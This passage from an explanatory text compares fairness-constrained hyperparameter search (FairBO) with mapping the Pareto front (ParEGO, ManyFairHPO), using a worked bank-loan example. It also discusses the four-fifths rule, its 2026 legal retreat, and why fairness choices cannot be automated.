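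Suppose the bank has trained A, B and E and set a disparity limit of 0.10. Only E meets the limit, so the error to beat is 0.24. For an untried configuration similar to D, the surrogates predict an error of 0.20 and a disparity of 0.09, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its expected improvement is 0.040 and its probability of meeting the limit is 0.69, so the product is 0.028. A configuration similar to B has a larger expected improvement, 0.09, because its predicted error is 0.15. But its predicted disparity is also 0.15, with the same standard deviation, so its probability of meeting the limit is only 0.006 and the product is 0.0006. FairBO therefore trains the configuration similar to D, which has the larger product.

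Until a trial meets the limit, FairBO has no baseline error to improve on, so it ignores error and picks the configuration most likely to meet the limit. In the loan example this might well be E, which at least gives the search a baseline.

The method extends to several fairness measures by multiplying in one probability for each, assuming they are independent. Perrone and colleagues tried this with random forests on the Adult income data, limiting the gaps in false positive rate, true positive rate and selection rate to 0.05 each. Adding limits made the selected models fairer, with a relatively small loss of accuracy.

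Noise is also a problem here. If the measured disparity has a standard error of 0.03, about the same as B's, a classifier with a true disparity of 0.12 will appear to meet a limit of 0.10 in about a quarter of validation samples. A search that tries a hundred configurations will probably find some classifiers like this. The developer could leave a margin by searching with a stricter limit, such as 0.07, but in the loan example that would rule out D.

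### FairBO against ParEGO

Perrone and colleagues first compared FairBO with random search and ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which minimises error alone. They tuned random forests on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS with a limit of 0.05 on the statistical parity gap. On Adult, FairBO reached its best model within the limit five times faster than random search. In one plotted run, ordinary Bayesian optimisation concentrated on accurate but unfair models and never met the limit. Random search met it only with models no more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome, which is about 76% accurate.

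They then ran ParEGO and the random-weights method of Paria and colleagues (using the Dragonfly library) on the Adult task with the same number of trials. These two methods found a better front overall, but FairBO found better models within the limit.

This is expected, since only FairBO was given the limit. In the loan example with 46 trials after the initial design, ParEGO would draw weights that favour D about eight times, while FairBO would use all 46 trials to search for accurate models with a disparity of at most 0.10. The size of the advantage is hard to judge because the test used one type of model, one dataset and one limit, and Perrone and colleagues present the result as a scatter plot without error figures.

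The advantage may be small when many configurations meet the limit, which could explain why the weighted mean performed about as well as a constrained search in the 2020 study by Schmucker and colleagues.

With linear models and a limit of 0.10, FairBO also had lower errors than four of five methods designed specifically for fairness on all three datasets. Its errors were 0.175 on Adult, 0.196 on German Credit and 0.307 on COMPAS. The fifth method, which builds the fairness condition into training, did better, with 0.164, 0.185 and 0.285. These are errors on the validation data that guided the tuning, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

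Tuning can reduce disparity even though none of the settings refers to a group. Perrone and colleagues found that the most influential settings were those that keep a model simple, such as the maximum depth of the trees in a random forest. They conjecture that a simpler model is less able to tell the groups apart. At the extreme, a model ignores its inputs and gives everyone the same answer, which satisfies every parity measure they used. A strict limit can therefore push the search towards models like E.

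### When tuning can't meet the limit

Wu and Wang (2021), in *FairAutoML*, show that a strict fairness limit may leave nothing worth deploying. They tuned models for four hours on a bank marketing dataset with a limit of 0.01 on the statistical parity gap. When the search could choose among seven types of model, the only models that met the limit were very inaccurate, and a search restricted to XGBoost found none that did.

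In a second experiment with the same time budget, Wu and Wang also trained each configuration with exponentiated gradient, a bias-mitigation method that retrains a model repeatedly and combines the results into a randomised classifier. This easily produced models that met the limit with decent accuracy. It also made some trials need 10 to 100 times more computation, so they designed a system that decides during the search which configurations are worth the extra computation.

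The mitigation method returns a randomised classifier, so some of its success may come from mixing models, which can fill in non-convex parts of the Pareto front. A bank that refuses to make loan decisions at random couldn't use such a classifier. Perrone and colleagues consider it an advantage of FairBO that the same applicant always gets the same answer.

If a hundred trials find nothing better than E within the limit, the bank learns that it needs better data, a mitigation method or a different limit. A search using a weighted mean always returns a model, so the bank gets no such warning.

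### Deciding early or late

A weight sets the rate at which the search trades error against disparity. Fixing it early saves trials because the whole search is directed at one trade-off. But few people who see "0.5" in a settings file will recognise it as a decision about how many extra mistakes a fairer model is worth, and with min–max normalisation even the developer may not know the rate.

A limit is easier to understand and to check. A manager, a regulator or an applicant can ask why the bank tolerates a disparity of 0.10 and not 0.05. But a bank that receives only D can't see how many more mistakes the limit causes. It doesn't learn that a limit of 0.12 would have meant 20 fewer mistakes per thousand applicants, or that 0.15 would have meant 50 fewer.

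Weerts and colleagues make a related objection. With a limit, the goal becomes finding the best permissible model, even if another model offers a much better trade-off. They prefer to map the front because fairness work goes through many rounds of discussion, and a set of models is more useful in those discussions than a single one. If the limit changes later, the bank can pick another model from the front, whereas it might have to rerun a constrained search. This advantage is smaller if the bank keeps a record of all the trials from the constrained search, since some may meet the new limit.

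Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, also favour the front. They agree with Perrone and colleagues that a constrained search is more efficient when the measure and a reasonable limit are known. But they consider it unrealistic to expect developers to know these, because the range of achievable disparities depends on the data and the model. For the loan data, a developer who guesses a limit of 0.05 gets E, and one who guesses 0.20 gets A.

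Mapping the front uses trials on models that nobody would deploy, such as E in the loan example. Choosing late also makes it easier to rationalise the choice. A bank that can see how much accuracy it loses with each reduction in disparity may pick the reduction that loses the least and justify it afterwards, which is harder if it announced a limit before the search.

The two approaches can be combined. A bank that would never accept a disparity above 0.15 but has no exact target below that could map only the part of the front at or below 0.15. Weerts and colleagues suggest research in this direction, so that searches don't waste computation on accurate but ethically questionable models. They knew of no study that compared such a hybrid with either approach alone.

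### Can the law supply the number?

Perrone and colleagues recommend a constrained search where laws or regulations already define an acceptable range, as the four-fifths rule does. This rule flags a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 and appears in the guidelines on how employers select staff in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

The rule can't justify a fixed limit on a difference, such as the 0.05 in Perrone and colleagues' experiments, because the gap it allows depends on the higher selection rate. It allows a gap of up to 0.166 when that rate is 0.83, as in the loan example, but only 0.004 when the rate is 0.02. The rule also applies to hiring and promotion, not loans. Weerts and colleagues warn that translating such a rule into a fairness metric takes several abstractions, which probably make the measurement invalid. They add that anti-discrimination law in the European Union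 depends heavily on context, which makes it hard to derive any fixed limit from the law in advance.

The rule also lost official support in June 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US government, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Justice Department argued that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent. The National Women's Law Center responds in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability* that this kind of liability rests on the statute and on Supreme Court precedent, and that it has led employers to examine their selection criteria more rigorously.

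The opinion doesn't change Title VII or bind the federal courts, as Berkshire Associates' *The DOJ’s Disparate Impact Memo* points out. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, also plans to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, and other agencies could keep using the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The four-fifths rule was never a strict legal limit. The EEOC notes in its regulatory plan that it can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

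The retreat extends beyond employment to consumer protection. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

Another legal idea, the search for alternatives that meet the same goal with less inequality, corresponds more closely to the Pareto front. The same employment guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016) have a section on considering suitable alternative selection procedures, and Wilms and Heitz describe a legal obligation to search for *less discriminatory alternatives*.

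Under the June opinion, this duty is narrow. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins's summary, the person who sues should have to identify an alternative that causes less disparity and serves the employer's legitimate needs equally well, including those for low cost and easy administration.

Suppose a court applied this test to the bank, and cost and administration were the same for every classifier. B would count as an alternative to F, since it is fairer and more accurate. B probably wouldn't count as an alternative to A, because it makes ten more mistakes per thousand applicants. The test is then almost the same as Pareto dominance, and the bank could defend any classifier on the true front, including A, which has the highest disparity of the six.

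But the bank knows only the front it found. Someone with a larger budget or another type of model might find a classifier that dominates A. Wilms and Heitz point out that one can't tell from a front built with a restricted class of models whether a better alternative exists. They propose comparing the bank's model with the theoretical front, which consists of separate cut-offs for each group. The comparison requires only good estimates of how repayment probabilities are distributed within each group. But a gap between the model and the theoretical front doesn't prove that the bank had a lawful alternative, because explicit group cut-offs may be illegal.

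For this purpose, a record of the whole search is more useful than a single model that meets a limit, because the bank can use it to show which alternatives it tried and how much accuracy or fairness each would have sacrificed.

### Several fairness measures and several people

So far the bank has had one measure of disparity. Robertson and colleagues built ManyFairHPO for cases where people disagree about the measure itself. It has three stages:

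1. An evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-III, searches for models that do well on predictive performance and several fairness measures at once, without any weights.
2. The people involved look at which measures conflict, discuss what could go wrong if one improves at another's expense, and agree on weights.
3. The program returns the model on the front with the lowest weighted sum.

The experiments used five datasets with random forests, XGBoost and neural networks. The five objectives were the F1 score, which combines precision and recall; three group fairness measures (statistical parity, equal opportunity and average odds); and one individual fairness measure, which checks whether people with the same true outcome get the same prediction.

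Robertson and colleagues measure the conflict between measures X and Y by comparing a search that optimises performance and X with one that optimises performance and Y. The *contrast* is how much less hypervolume the first search achieves than the second when both are judged on performance and Y. A large contrast means that optimising X does little for Y. The conflicts varied strongly between datasets, so a developer can't look them up in advance.

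Optimizing all five objectives together seemed to work nearly as well as searching separately for performance and one fairness measure at a time. Across the tasks, the hypervolumes from the two approaches had a correlation of 0.991. The correlation could be this high even if the joint search were consistently a little worse, so it doesn't show on its own that the approaches are equally good. But the joint search covered all four fairness measures in 1,000 trials, while the separate searches used 1,000 trials for each measure.

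ManyFairHPO also did well against exponentiated gradient, the method that Wu and Wang used. For statistical parity, its models dominated in most trials for nine of 12 combinations of dataset and model type. For average odds, Robertson and colleagues report seven of 12, though their table shows eight. Exponentiated gradient won consistently with random forests on the law school data. In the comparison, exponentiated gradient was given only the most accurate configuration, while ManyFairHPO could choose from its whole front.

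On COMPAS with random forests, a search for statistical parity found models that did better on the other three fairness measures than searches that targeted those measures directly. Robertson and colleagues trace this to a single model, so it may have been luck.

In their hypothetical case study, a law school wants high academic standards and a diversity committee wants more equal admission rates. The two begin with equal weights on F1 and statistical parity. The analysis then shows that group and individual fairness conflict. Of two models with similar error, the group-fair one accepts 13% of Black applicants, with an 18-percentage-point gap in acceptance rates, while the individually fair one accepts 8%, with a 23-point gap.

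The group-fair model also accepts more applicants who are labelled unqualified in the data. If these students struggled, their results could reinforce the prejudice the policy was meant to counter and enter the training data for the next model. The two sides therefore agree on new weights of 0.5 for F1, 0.2 for statistical parity and 0.3 for individual fairness, and the selected model has an F1 score of 0.7.

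The case study involved no real university or committee, so it shows how the procedure works but not that people would reach agreement through it. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure depends on honest participation and on a compromise being possible.

The last stage also brings back the problem with weighted means. If the bank's managers saw all five classifiers on the front and then chose one by weighted mean, they could never get C or D. Robertson and colleagues allow for more complex formulas in place of the weighted sum. ParEGO's score would give the managers D at equal weights. With only five classifiers, they could also pick one directly, without a formula.

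### What the bank still has to decide

Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness can't be automated, whichever way the search handles the trade-off. Someone has to decide which groups are at risk, and categories such as race are hard to measure. Someone also has to ask where the data came from. Arrest records, for example, partly reflect where the police choose to patrol, which no one can tell from the records alone. The bank's 1,000 cases include only people who received loans, so a classifier could score well on both objectives and still treat badly the kinds of applicants the bank used to refuse.

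The choice of problem comes even earlier than the choice of trade-off. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a city that could use machine learning to catch welfare fraud or to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Tuning can make either system more accurate, but it doesn't help the city choose between them.

They also worry that a tool with a fairness setting will make its users less careful. People tend to trust automated suggestions even when other information contradicts them, and a developer may assume that the software has chosen the right objective as well as the best model. They recommend that such tools slow users down at important choices and warn them when a group is too small for a reliable estimate.

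Sometimes the best remedy is to change how predictions are used rather than the model itself. If a system wrongly predicts that some defendants will reoffend, a court can reduce the harm by sending flagged defendants to a community programme instead of jail. Similarly, a bank could offer a smaller loan where it would otherwise refuse one, which would reduce the harm to applicants the classifier wrongly rejects.
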